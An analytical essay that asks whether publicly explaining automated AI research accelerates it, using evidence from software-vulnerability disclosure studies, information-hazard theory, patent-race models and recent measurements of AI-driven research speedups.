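# Does publicly explaining automated AI research speed it up? Evidence from vulnerability disclosure

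## Automated AI research and what an explanation of it could add

Automated AI research means AI systems doing AI research and development: choosing experiments, writing the code for them, running them and interpreting the results. The leading AI developers now give a growing share of this work to their own models. Someone who understands how that works and where it may lead can explain it to the public, but first has to consider whether a clear explanation would speed up this automation.

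An explanation might do harm by drawing a reader's attention to something the reader would otherwise have ignored, or by teaching the reader something they couldn't easily have worked out. The usual reply is that the people in a position to use the information already have it. Silence also has a drawback, because legislators can't weigh a request about automated AI research if nobody has told them what it is about. One such request is an open letter asking the government to support work on tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. More than 1,300 employees of American frontier AI companies (the ones building the most capable models) have signed it, according to Fist and Khan of the Institute for Progress, a think tank. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a set of figures on how the company's own researchers use AI, begins with a similar reason for publishing, which is that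 people need to understand how the most capable systems develop if they are to have a say in it.

Both the worry and the reply are claims about how readers use what they read. Nobody has measured this well for AI research. People have argued for decades over whether publishing a software flaw helps attackers, and security researchers have measured something similar in that setting. Much of the evidence below comes from their work.

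### The research loop and how far it has come

A researcher proposes an experiment, writes and runs the code, and uses the result to choose the next experiment. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) is a test that splits this loop between two AI models. The Researcher decides what to try and what to conclude, and the Coder writes the code, runs it and reports back. The Coder stays the same in every run, so differences in the outcome come from the choice of experiments, which people in the field call research taste.

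In one of their example tasks, the Researcher has to pick 500 million tokens (word fragments) of training text from a messy pool of about 5 billion in nine languages, so that a small language model trained on the selection predicts clean text as well as possible. The first experiment is a baseline that gives each language an equal share, takes documents in the order they come, and repeats the Zulu and Basque text because there isn't enough of it. The Coder builds the selection, trains the model and reports the error for each language. The Researcher then decides what to change, and the loop repeats until it has used 40 hours on a single high-end Nvidia chip or 120 hours have passed.

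Jaffe and Sherburn ran 20 models on eight tasks of this general kind and recruited 24 human experts, who worked through the same Coder with the same budget. Their main measure is how much computing time a model needs to match the best human attempt. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The efficiency of the best models doubled every 14 months until December 2025, and has doubled about every three months since. The quality of the final result, ignoring computing time, has doubled about every 14.6 months over the whole period, with no similar acceleration.

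They also had an AI model sort 540 of the submissions by originality, and none contained a component that was missing from the existing literature. The human experts' submissions contained no inventions either, so the finding may reflect what a 40-hour task rewards rather than an inability of the models to invent. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring rule on four of the tasks, so that models had to build their own measure of progress, efficiency fell by about half, though four tasks are too few for statistical significance. This result is more worrying for anyone extrapolating to real research, because real research problems rarely come with a scoring rule.

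Internal company figures show heavy use of AI under human direction. By mid-August 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's research organisation were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour, whereas before June they had run for less time than people worked. These figures measure running time, not useful output. OpenAI also says it has reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined tasks, some of which would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities. Over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed at least one human intervention, and high-level planning made up a tiny share of what the agents wrote. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* similarly reports that the company delegates more and more of the work, but that no system yet designs and develops its own successor unaided.

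It is harder to establish whether all this activity makes AI improve faster. The closest outside look is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks reviewing Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR found that Anthropic's models are improving on well-defined tasks at about twice their earlier pace, and tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80% of the current acceleration. The factor of two is uncertain. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and drops to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. Fist and Khan add that, as of August 2026, the research group Epoch AI's public index of AI capabilities showed no recent speedup.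 Outsiders can't easily reconcile the two findings, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

### Whether progress will accelerate or level off

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) held a closed workshop on automated AI research in July 2025 with researchers from AI companies, government officials, academics and forecasters. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports that the participants reached no consensus and kept talking past each other because they had different ideas of how research works.

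In an explosion, AI takes over a rising fraction of the work, each improvement makes the next one easier to find, and productivity gains grow from 20% to tenfold and then a hundredfold. A "fizzle" starts the same way, but the returns to research effort are too low to sustain it, and capabilities level off even though machines do most of the work. Others at the workshop had in mind Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science that speeding up one part of a process helps less and less once the remaining parts limit the overall speed. If AI writes code in seconds but people still have to come up with new research programmes, the speed of research is limited by how quickly people can do that. In an "expanding pie" scenario, progress may be very fast but keeps requiring new kinds of human contribution that AI can't yet supply.

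Toner and colleagues doubt that new data will settle how fast progress will be, because each side can fit the other's evidence into its own view. When someone who expects slow progress points to a task that models do badly, someone who expects fast progress blames the software tools around the model and predicts that performance will jump once they improve. People who expect fast progress see a rising share of automated tasks as acceleration, but skeptics reply that those tasks were the easy ones to specify and check.

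Evidence from late 2026 largely matches their predictions. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) works backwards from METR's factor of two. Capabilities grow through more computing power and better algorithms. If computing power grew no faster than before, algorithms must have improved perhaps two to three times as fast for the overall rate of progress to double. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two contribute about equally, effective labour must have risen by the square of that speedup, or four to nine times. Cotra settles on roughly ten, since the easy discoveries are made first and later ones need more work. If AI already multiplies its developers' labour tenfold, the next models should arrive sooner and multiply it further.

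The steps are reasonable, but the answer depends heavily on the starting number. If we start from METR's low figure of 1.1, the same arithmetic requires labour to rise by only about a third to a half. A sceptic can also object that both METR's results and Jaffe and Sherburn's come mostly from tasks with clear answers, where the sceptic expected AI to do well.

Jaffe and Sherburn put their three-month doubling into Cunningham and colleagues' economic model of self-improving AI, and the result depends heavily on how much of the research process still involves humans. If AI directs every experiment and no research money goes to people, progress sustains itself across most of the range that Cunningham and colleagues consider plausible. If a third of the spending still goes to human researchers, progress sustains itself only in the upper half of that range, and not at all once experiments take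 more than about 30% of the budget. Jaffe and Sherburn call these naive extrapolations, which seems right.

The disagreement matters to someone deciding whether to publish because it is partly about what developers lack. If they lack good methods, a text that contains one could help them a lot, but if they lack chips or people who can pick the right problems, most texts would change little.

### What a reader can learn from an explanation

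A reader of a text about automated AI research might learn that such research is possible, that it matters, or how to do it, or might get the code to do it. People who argue about whether publishing is dangerous are often thinking of different items on this list.

*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that comes from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Bostrom sorts these hazards partly by the form the information takes. A *data hazard* comes from specifics, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An *idea hazard* comes from a general idea without the details. Bostrom's example is the idea of using a fission reaction to make a bomb, which may be all the guidance a well-prepared developer needs. Merely demonstrating that something can be done is also an idea hazard, because it shows others that their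 effort won't be wasted. An *attention hazard* comes from drawing attention to ideas or data that are already public.

Bostrom thinks that discussing an idea can do further harm even when the idea is already public. Someone looking for a way to do damage has to search through countless options, and discussing the most potent ones shortens the search. Concealment can also shorten it, because an adversary who notices an attempt to hide something may conclude that it is valuable.

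These hazards change readers' behaviour in two ways. Publication has an **attention effect** when it leads readers to pursue something they could already have found out. It has a **knowledge effect** when it tells them how to do something they could not do before, or could do only with more time, money or effort.

| What the reader learns | Example | Bostrom's term | Effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
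| That it is possible | AI can choose experiments as efficiently as an expert | Idea hazard | Attention if the result was already public; otherwise it can save a costly search, a knowledge effect |
| That it matters | Whoever automates research first may pull far ahead | Attention hazard | Attention |
| How to do it | A way of organising AI agents that gets more out of each experiment | Idea hazard, closer to a data hazard as the detail grows | Knowledge |
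| The code to do it | Working software, prompts and training data | Data hazard | Knowledge |

Most public explanations, meaning texts for a general or policy audience, are in the upper half of the table. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*, a magazine article from 2025, is typical. It says that companies could run thousands or millions of copies of an AI researcher, and that each generation might design the next, which could leave less time to deal with every other risk from AI. It also covers bottlenecks, such as chips and real-world data, but nobody could build anything from the article.

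Besides its results, the technical paper *TasteVal* describes a change to the set-up that keeps the Researcher thinking while an experiment runs. Jaffe and Sherburn estimate that this raises efficiency by a factor of 1.38, at 53% more cost. The confidence interval runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so there may be no gain. They treat better-chosen experiments as equivalent to more computing power, so this kind of change could help make up for a developer's shortage of chips, which an account of why automated research matters could not do.

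The reply that insiders already know applies better to the lower half of the table than to the upper half. A reader who already knows a method can't learn it again, but may not have acted on it. How much an explanation could still prompt action depends on the reader. OpenAI has announced that it wants an automated AI researcher by March 2028, so its staff have little need for an article explaining that the subject is important. Toner and colleagues observe that outside the frontier developers, many circles have barely heard of automated AI research, which was one of their reasons for holding the workshop. If public explanations have an attention effect, it is most likely to appear in those circles.

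### What "speeding it up" can mean

An explanation could help the leader, the developer closest to a given capability, reach it sooner. It could narrow the gap between the leader and its followers, the developers behind it. Or it could draw more people and money into the field, though the results might take years to appear and nobody could trace them to a single text.

Publishing a method can speed up followers without speeding up the leader. Suppose it lets a follower reach some capability nine months after the leader instead of twelve, and the leader's date doesn't change. Those three months don't matter to someone who cares only about when the capability first exists, but they are a loss to anyone who cares about how many developers have it or how long the leader can pause for safety work without being caught.

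Anthropic evidently worries about a knowledge effect on followers, since it described its redactions to METR's report as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". The redactions show that a developer with a detailed view of how AI speeds up its research considers some of those details worth hiding, even though it agreed to publish the conclusion that AI has sped up its research. They don't show that the redacted passages would have helped a rival much, because a company has commercial reasons to be cautious.

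The gap can also affect the leader. Bostrom, writing about military technology, suggests that secrets may leak faster the further ahead a country gets. If so, racing ahead lengthens the lead very little, and both sides reach more destructive weapons sooner. Toner and colleagues expect competitive pressure to push even developers who dislike the consequences to automate as fast as they can, so a narrower gap may also make a leader hurry. A text that teaches only followers might therefore still indirectly speed up the leader a little.

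Bostrom's paper lists the ways information can do harm, but he deliberately leaves open how common or serious they are. Judging that requires cases with a record of what became public, when, and what people then did.

### Software flaws as a source of evidence

A *vulnerability*, or flaw, is a defect in software that lets someone break its security. A well-known example, Heartbleed, was in OpenSSL, a free library that many websites used to encrypt their traffic. A computer could check that another was still connected by sending it a short message and stating the message's length, and the other computer would send the message back. OpenSSL didn't check that the stated length was correct. An attacker could therefore send a single byte, claim to have sent about 64,000, and get back other data from the computer's memory, which might include passwords.

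An *exploit* is a working method or program that uses a vulnerability, and exploitation is the use of an exploit in real attacks. A *patch* is a change to the software that removes the vulnerability; for Heartbleed, it added the missing check. A patch protects only those who install it, and attackers can compare the old code with the new to learn where to look for the vulnerability.

Most of what researchers can count comes from two public lists. The *CVE* (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) system, which the nonprofit MITRE started in 1999, gives each disclosed vulnerability an identifier and a record. Heartbleed, for example, is CVE-2014-0160. A CVE record confirms that a flaw exists, but not that anyone has attacked it. The second list is the catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities, or *KEVs*, which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency has kept since November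 2021. The agency adds a flaw once it has reliable evidence of real attacks. The listing date can be a poor guide to when a flaw was first attacked. Heartbleed became public in April 2014 but entered the catalogue in 2022.

A *zero-day* is a vulnerability that attackers use before its public disclosure, so called because defenders have had zero days to prepare. Zero-days matter here because they are the cases in which some attackers did already know about the vulnerability.

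People who find a software flaw have to decide whom to tell. Under *full disclosure* they tell everyone at once, which warns users and embarrasses the software's maker into acting, but also informs attackers before a patch exists. Under *coordinated disclosure* they tell the maker first and the public later, often after a fixed period; Google's Project Zero team generally allows 90 days. This debate resembles the one about explaining automated AI research. Critics of publication say it gives attackers knowledge they would otherwise have lacked. Supporters reply that capable attackers find the same flaws themselves, and can point to cases like Heartbleed, which a Google engineer and a Finnish security company discovered independently within weeks of each other.

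Security researchers can test these claims because they have thousands of dated publications and some count of the attacks that followed, from the KEV catalogue and the sensors that security companies run on their customers' networks. AI research has neither kind of data. No register records when a developer adopted an idea or where it came from, there are very few leading developers, and a team with inside access to one of them could narrow the speedup only to between 1.1 and 2.9.

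Publications about software flaws also differ in what readers can learn from them. Readers can learn from a bare CVE record that a flaw exists, from a high severity score that it matters, and from a technical write-up how to exploit it. Sometimes a researcher also posts a working exploit that anyone can run. These correspond closely to the four things a reader can learn about automated AI research, and for software flaws we can examine which of them attackers respond to.

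## How publication can speed up its readers: a model

An attacker will use a software flaw only after hearing of it, and only if the expected gain exceeds the cost of getting a working exploit. *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?* (Arora, Nandkumar and Telang, 2006) turns this into an equation for the number of attacks. Publication can affect whether attackers hear of the flaw (an attention effect) and whether the gain from using it exceeds the cost (a knowledge effect). With a few changes, the equation can also describe research teams that read about a new way of working.

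### The attack equation

Suppose a fraction n of all computers have the flaw, and their owners have patched a fraction θ (theta) of them. An attacker who picks targets at random succeeds with probability n(1 − θ). If each success is worth ρ (rho) and each attempt costs c, the average profit per attempt is ρn(1 − θ) − c. The attacker can make at most κ (kappa) attempts in a given period. Since every attempt has the same expected profit, if one is worth making, the attacker will make all κ, for an expected total profit of κ(ρn(1 − θ) − c).

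Before the first attempt, the attacker has to write, find or buy an exploit. A skilled programmer can do this cheaply. A "script kiddie", someone who can only run other people's tools, may have to wait until somebody posts one. Arora and colleagues therefore let the cost vary between attackers, and write F(x) for the share of attackers whose cost is below x. If there are N attackers and a share m of them has heard of the flaw, then

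**attacks = N × m × κ × F(κ(ρn(1 − θ) − c))**

(The printed equation has ρ in a slightly different place, but this version follows from the paper's own formula for an attacker's profit.)

To illustrate the equation with invented numbers, suppose 10% of computers have the flaw, owners have patched 40% of those, a success is worth $50 and an attempt costs $1. An attempt then succeeds 6% of the time, so it brings in $3 on average and makes a profit of $2. An attacker who can make 1,000 attempts gains $2,000, so anyone who can get an exploit for less than that will attack. If there are 10,000 potential attackers, 5% have heard of the flaw, and 20% of those can get an exploit for less than $2,000, then 100 of them attack and make 100,000 attempts in total.

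If publishing the flaw raises awareness from 5% to 10%, attacks double. If the publication includes an exploit, and the share of attackers able to attack rises from 20% to 60%, attacks triple. If both happen, attacks rise sixfold. Because the model multiplies these two percentages, raising one adds few attacks when the other is close to zero.

Patching reduces the gain. If the patched share goes from 40% to 80%, an attempt earns $1 and costs $1, so nobody attacks. But attackers also learn from a patch, and may do so faster than users install it. Arora and colleagues concluded that they couldn't determine from theory alone whether attacks would rise or fall, and then counted attacks on decoy computers.

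The share m can't exceed one, which limits the attention effect. If 80% of attackers already know about a flaw, telling the rest can raise attacks by at most a quarter, whereas if 1% know, it could multiply them by a hundred. Saying that the people who matter already know amounts to claiming that m is close to one among them. Even if that's true, a publication can still make their work easier.

The equation probably overstates the effect of attention, because it gives people who learn of a flaw from a publication the same skill as those who already knew of it. Skilled attackers go looking for flaws, so the newcomers are likely to be worse at using them.

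### From attackers to research teams

The translation to automated AI research is fairly direct:

| Symbol | Attacks on software | Automated AI research | What publication can do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| N | Attackers | Teams that might do it | Draw people into the field |
| m | Share aware of the flaw | Share that takes the possibility seriously | Raise it (attention) |
| κ | Attempts each attacker can make | Experiments each team can run with its chips and staff | Little directly, unless it teaches a more efficient method |
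| F | Share who can get an exploit cheaply enough | Share who can build a working set-up of AI agents cheaply enough | Raise it by lowering the cost of entry (knowledge) |
| ρ | Value of a successful attack | Value of a successful experiment | Change what teams believe it is worth |
| n(1 − θ) | Chance that an attempt succeeds | Chance that an experiment pays off | Raise it by teaching better choices |
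| c | Cost of an attempt | Cost of an experiment | Lower it with better tools |

The patched share θ has no counterpart of its own, since nobody can install an update that stops automated research from paying off.

Arora and colleagues assume that every attacker has the same capacity, but research teams differ enormously in chips and staff. This matters because κ appears twice in the equation. A team with ten times the computing power can run ten times as many experiments, so it can justify spending ten times as much on the set-up. The teams with the most chips have probably paid the cost of entry already. When a publication lowers that cost, the teams that enter as a result will mostly be smaller, and each will add less research than a large team would.

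The equation also leaves out competition. Arora and colleagues point out that a computer is worth less to an attacker if another attacker already controls it, but they do not account for this. The omission is more serious in research, because a result is often worth most to whoever gets it first.

Vulnerability disclosure and AI research also differ in what we want to know. For AI research, we need to know how much time a publication saves each reader, and whether that reader was going to reach the capability first. Counting the teams that the publication brings in isn't enough, because a second team that reaches a capability doesn't make the first one reach it any sooner, whereas twice as many attacks do roughly twice the damage.

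### Which readers gain

In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) ask whether publishing AI research does more to help people misuse it or to help people guard against misuse. They suggest that two factors determine how much a publication helps would-be misusers.

One is **counterfactual possession**, which means having the knowledge anyway, without the publication in question. A reader might discover it independently, hear it from somebody else who has, or read it in a later publication by another group. (Shevlane and Dafoe would not let a researcher use that last possibility as a reason to publish, because everyone in the field could do the same.)

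Earlier writers on security had used the same idea. Swire (2004), in *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, sorted cases by how much disclosure helps attackers, by revealing weaknesses they would have missed, and how much it helps defenders. Swire wanted to explain why soldiers believe in secrecy and open-source programmers don't, and attributed the difference partly to how often an attacker can try. A hidden minefield can surprise the first people to cross it, but attackers can easily probe a firewall over and over, and will learn its weaknesses whether or not anyone publishes them. Similarly, a research team that can run many experiments should depend less on publications, since it can find out by experiment what another team would have to read.

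Shapiro and Siegel (2010), in *Is this Paper Dangerous?*, considered when a government should release information that terrorists could use. They found that releasing details of a weakness does less harm when terrorists probably know about it already, and suggested judging this by how easily someone could observe the weakness. Anyone could discover, for example, that trains carried volatile chemicals within blocks of the centre of American government. But if the swabs used at airports routinely missed a certain class of explosive, terrorists would need substantial research to find that out, so the government would do better not to disclose it.

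The other filter is the reader's **capacity to absorb and apply** what a publication contains. The reader has to come across the publication, understand it, and have whatever else is needed to use it. Some publications are sufficient by themselves, while others are useless without a large investment. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom gives a reason why this favours those already in the field: firms do original research partly to keep up the skills they need to use other people's. He adds that copying an idea takes time and effort even when its originator explains it freely.

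The filters work against each other, because the readers best able to use a method are also the most likely to have found it already, and those who would never have found it mostly can't use it. Shevlane and Dafoe conclude that the biggest gains go to readers in a "Goldilocks zone", who can apply the knowledge but couldn't discover it. Shapiro and Siegel mention a case that seems to fit. Masami Tsuchiya, a chemist in the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, reportedly worked out how to make the nerve agent VX only after finding the formula of a precursor in a chemistry magazine. Most people who saw that issue couldn't have used the formula, and a state weapons laboratory wouldn't have needed it.

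Where the zone lies depends on what someone publishes. If only a handful of the world's best scientists could have had an idea, even very strong teams gain from reading it. Ready-made exploit code extends the zone down to script kiddies. One AI paper can help teams at several levels. Its central insight helps strong teams that had nearly reached it themselves, while its code matters more to weaker teams, because strong ones can rewrite the code from the description. The trained model is most useful to teams that can't afford to train their own.

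Shevlane and Dafoe wrote mainly about deliberate misuse, and most AI developers aren't trying to hurt anyone. But an appendix to the longer version of *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* extends the framework to people who use a technology carelessly or care more about other goals than about its risks. The two filters also don't depend on the reader's motives, so it seems reasonable to apply them to research teams.

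### How much time a reader saves

Putting the filters together gives an estimate of how much sooner a reader has the knowledge because of a publication:

**expected time saved = (chance that the reader did not already know) × (chance that the reader absorbs it and acts) × (time until the reader would have found out)**

This covers the knowledge effect. The attention effect depends instead on the chance that the reader wasn't already pursuing the idea and on how long they would otherwise have taken to start.

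Consider a text that describes a useful method for automating research, and three readers of it. All of the inputs here are invented:

| Reader | Chance it did not know | Chance it absorbs and acts | Months until it would have found out | Expected months saved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leader | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.01 |
| Follower | 0.6 | 0.5 | 4 | 1.2 |
| Small newcomer | 0.95 | 0.01 | 12 | 0.11 |

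In this table, publication speeds up the follower most, because the follower has something to learn and a reasonable chance of using it. The newcomer has by far the most to learn but almost certainly won't use it. "Insiders already know" is a good argument about the leader but a poor one about the follower, though both are AI developers and an outsider might well call both insiders.

Learning a method four months early lets a team finish four months early only if it was stuck without the method. If the team could carry on without it, and the method makes its research faster by a factor s, learning it d months early brings the finish forward by d(1 − 1/s) months. If s is 1.38, which generously treats Jaffe and Sherburn's estimated gain from thinking during experiments as pure speed, a team that learns the method four months early does about 5.5 months' worth of work, at its old speed, in those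 four months. The extra 1.5 months' worth would have taken 1.1 months at the new speed, so the team finishes 1.1 months sooner. The formula is best read as an upper limit, and the example below keeps the full four months for simplicity.

### The first arrival and the gap

A capability first exists when the first team reaches it. Suppose that without the publication the leader is 24 months from some milestone and the follower is 36 months away (these numbers are also invented). The publication has a 5% chance of saving the leader 0.2 months, so on average the milestone comes 0.01 months sooner, or about seven hours. It has a 30% chance of saving the follower four months, so on average the follower arrives 1.2 months sooner and the gap shrinks from 12 months to about 10.8. Even if the follower saves the full four months, it arrives in month 32, eight months after the leader. The publication's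 average effect on the gap is therefore more than a hundred times its direct effect on when the milestone is first reached.

With these fixed dates, the follower would have to save more than 12 months to change when the milestone happens. Real dates are uncertain, so the follower matters more than the example suggests. If the follower has a 5% chance of arriving first even without help, its savings bring the milestone forward by roughly 0.05 × 1.2 = 0.06 months on average, which is six times the effect through the leader. The two effects are equal when the follower's chance of arriving first is a little under 1%. So when estimating the milestone's date, we can ignore help to followers only if we are very confident about who will arrive first.

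Whether a follower can overtake the leader depends on what it learns. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) gives a simple model in which a follower advances partly through its own research and partly through diffusion, meaning knowledge that reaches it from the leader. Each month, diffusion closes a fixed share δ (delta) of the capability gap G between them. If the leader advances at a steady speed ν (nu) and the follower's own research advances at speed a, the gap changes at the rate ν − a − δG. It settles when this rate is zero, at G = (ν − a)/δ.

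Doubling diffusion in this model halves the gap but never closes it, because the follower has less to copy as it gets closer and nothing once it draws level. Gan proves that the follower never overtakes a leader that advances at least as fast as the follower would through its own research alone. An account of what the leading developers already do would mainly increase diffusion, so by itself it could bring followers closer without putting them ahead. If the follower copies a method for automating research, its own research also speeds up. But the leader already has that method, so the follower would still need some other advantage, such as more chips, to get ahead.

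The gap also determines how long a leader can stop before the follower catches up. In Gan's main scenario, the follower is six months behind and would take 12 months to catch up with a leader that halted, because diffusion slows as the gap closes. Both figures are assumptions, and they imply that 81% of the follower's initial progress comes from diffusion. If the gap is at its resting point, this pause is inversely proportional to δ under Gan's constant-speed formulas, so 10% more diffusion would cut a 12-month pause to about 10.9 months. Diffusion here means all the knowledge that reaches the follower from the leader, so a single magazine article is unlikely to add close to 10%.

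Bostrom reached a similar view of openness in general. He expected more openness to speed up AI development only modestly, and worried more that it would make the race closer. If a leader needs six more months to make a finished system safe, it can do that work only if every careless rival is at least six months behind.

### If the leader speeds up in response

So far the model has assumed that the leader works at the same pace whatever the follower does. Suppose instead that the leader sees the follower gaining and works 1% faster. Over 24 months, this brings the milestone forward by 0.24 months, or about a week, which is 24 times what the leader saved by reading the text. A speedup of 0.04% would be enough to match that direct effect. If the leader reacts only in the 30% of cases where the follower benefits, the 1% speedup brings the milestone forward by an average of 0.07 months.

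This makes the leader's reaction the most important number in the example, and also the hardest to estimate. Economists have studied it in models of patent races, in which firms compete to finish an invention first. In the main model of *Racing with Uncertainty* (1987), by Harris and Vickers, the leader tries harder than the follower, and both try harder as the gap closes. In the model in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, a firm that is behind competes hard if it has some chance of jumping ahead, but should drop out if the leader can be sure of staying in front. By that logic, a publication could matter a great deal if it gave a follower its first real chance of overtaking, but could have almost no effect if it helped the follower slightly and still left it with no real chance.

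Participants in lab experiments have followed these predictions only in part. Zizzo tested Harris and Vickers's model in a paper also called *Racing with uncertainty* and found that the size of the gap mostly didn't affect investment in the way the model predicts. Leaders invested no more than followers who weren't far behind. Kassab and Xie (2025), in *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, found that randomly paired competitors put in the most effort on average when they were tied, which fits the idea that a close race makes people work harder.

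In a more recent experiment, reported in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), players raced to develop AI and chose between safe development and an unsafe option that offered speed and a chance to catch up. Players who were behind were more inclined to choose the unsafe option, and players also responded to their opponent's last move. Helping a follower could therefore make it less tempted to choose the unsafe option, since it would be less far behind, but if it still did, the leader might copy it.

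The leader also needs room to speed up. If competition already has it automating as fast as it can, as Toner and colleagues expect, it can't easily go another 1% faster when a rival gains a month. The response is more plausible from a leader with resources to redirect, such as chips it now uses for safety research or serving customers but could use to make its next model more capable.

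## Whether publishing a software flaw brings more attacks or earlier ones

Publishing a flaw can cause extra attacks, or it can bring forward attacks that would have happened anyway. Suppose a flaw would attract 1,000 attacks, spread evenly over two years, if its finder told only the software's maker. If the finder tells everyone, it might attract 1,500 attacks over the two years, or the same 1,000 within one year, again spread evenly. Someone who counts only the first six months will see more attacks in both cases (375 or 500 instead of 250) and won't know which has happened.

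Earlier attacks can do more damage even if the total number of attacks stays the same, because fewer users have installed a patch by then. Changes in the timing of attacks are more useful evidence about automated AI research than changes in their number, because the worry there is mainly about speed.

The studies of these effects cover attacks from 2002 to 2020, before the surge of newly published flaws in 2026. But they compare flaws before and after publication, or flaws that became public in different ways, whereas a simple count of recent attacks can't separate the effect of publication from other causes.

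### Whether the total rises

Arora and colleagues counted attacks on 14 honeypots, decoy computers with no real users. Nobody has a legitimate reason to contact a honeypot, so attacks are much easier to pick out in its traffic. The researchers recorded everything that reached these machines during nine periods of five to seven days between November 2002 and December 2003. They then searched the recordings for the characteristic patterns of attacks on 328 flaws chosen at random from the CVE records. Because they had kept the recordings, they could also find attacks on flaws that had not yet been published when the attacks took place.

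Secret flaws attracted an average of 0.55 attacks per honeypot per day, compared with 0.45 for public flaws without a patch and 0.07 for patched ones. These averages compare different flaws at different times, so the small drop from secret to unpatched public flaws may not be an effect of publication. Only 44 of the 328 flaws attracted any attacks, so a burst of attacks on one flaw can move a group's average. Secret flaws averaged 2.38 attacks a day in the first period and never more than 0.30 after that. The standard error for the first period is 2.22, nearly as large as the average, which suggests that a single flaw accounted for most of those attacks.

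To avoid this problem, they subtracted the change in attacks on secret flaws from the change in attacks on public, unpatched flaws for each pair of successive periods, so that a general rise or fall in attacks would cancel out. Publication appeared to add an average of 0.74 attacks per honeypot per day over the eight intervals, with a standard error of 0.33.

This number appears to contain a sign error. Between the third and fourth periods, attacks on public flaws fell from 2.24 to 0.28 a day, but the printed table enters this as an increase of 1.96. With the sign corrected, the average effect is about 0.27. And because the ups and downs in between cancel, only the first and last periods matter:

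**((0.01 − 0.22) − (0.006 − 2.38)) / 8 ≈ 0.27**

Over the whole study, attacks on public flaws fell from 0.22 to 0.01 a day, and attacks on secret flaws fell from 2.38 to 0.006. The apparent effect of publication therefore comes from a burst of attacks on secret flaws that occurred in the first period and had ended by the second. Without the first period, the estimate is slightly below zero.

The paper's regression gives a better estimate. It compares each flaw with itself at other times, adjusts for the period, and implies that publishing a flaw adds about 0.11 attacks per honeypot per day. But 0.11 is the difference between two estimates with standard errors of 0.14 and 0.09, so the true effect could well be zero. The estimate may also rest on very few flaws. Over the year, the number of secret flaws fell from 38 to 5 and the number of patched ones rose from 210 to 244, while the number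 of public, unpatched flaws stayed at about 80. Most of the flaws that stopped being secret were probably patched the same day, so they can't show the effect of publication alone.

Honeypots also give only a partial view of attackers, because they attract automated attacks aimed at any connected machine but miss attackers who target a particular company. They hold nothing valuable, so they can't show how much harm an attack would have done.

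Bilge and Dumitras (2012), in *Before We Knew It*, found a far larger increase, but for an unusual group of flaws. They worked at Symantec, an antivirus company, and had records from 11 million of its customers' computers. The records listed the programs these computers had downloaded since February 2008, harmless or not, and the malicious files that Symantec's software had detected. Bilge and Dumitras took malicious files that exploited a known flaw and checked when each had first appeared among the downloads. If a file had appeared before the flaw became public, attackers had been using the flaw as a zero-day.

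They found 18 such flaws, 11 of which nobody had previously known to be zero-days. Attackers had been using them for an average of 312 days before disclosure, and probably longer, since the records begin in February 2008. After disclosure, the number of attacks grew by a factor of 2 to 100,000.

A rise of 100,000 times, or five orders of magnitude, is possible only because exploits for some of these flaws had reached very few computers before disclosure. Fifteen of the 18 had reached no more than 102 of the 11 million computers, and four had reached just one. If an exploit spreads from one computer to 5,000, attacks have grown 5,000-fold, but more than 99.9% of the computers still haven't been attacked. The other three had already reached between 20,000 and 1.5 million computers, which left much less room for growth. So "up to five orders of magnitude" describes the extreme case rather than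 the usual rise after disclosure.

Bilge and Dumitras also used different measures before and after disclosure, counting downloads before and antivirus detections after. One computer could add to the detection count many times, since Symantec's software had reported 225 million detections on 9 million computers, an average of 25 each.

Their method of finding flaws also favours large increases. They could identify a zero-day only if antivirus software later recognised files that used it, so they would probably have missed a flaw that attackers stopped using as soon as it became public. Bilge and Dumitras note in a later summary, *Investigating Zero-Day Attacks* (2013), that Symantec's analysts had reported 43 zero-days for the same years, and that the method in their study missed about eight of these a year. It tended to miss highly targeted attacks, among others. The study also had no comparison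 group of zero-days that stayed secret. People may have noticed and disclosed some flaws because attacks on them were already spreading, in which case some of the growth would have happened without disclosure.

Even so, an increase of thousands of times is unlikely to be purely an artefact. The attack equation also allows the largest attention effect when only a few attackers know about a flaw. The original attackers already had a working exploit, so most of the growth presumably came from other people who started using it.

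Most flaws become public eventually, if only because the maker releases a patch, so the finder of a flaw usually decides whether everyone hears about it at once. These before-and-after comparisons don't match that choice. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (Mitra and Ransbotham, 2015) therefore compares full disclosure with coordinated disclosure, which it calls limited disclosure. The data were 2.4 billion alerts from intrusion detection systems at 960 firms, which flag network traffic that matches the pattern of a known attack (Ransbotham and Mitra, 2016, *Should people who discover a software vulnerability make the information public?*, LSE Business Review). The total number of attacks was about the same for both kinds of disclosure.

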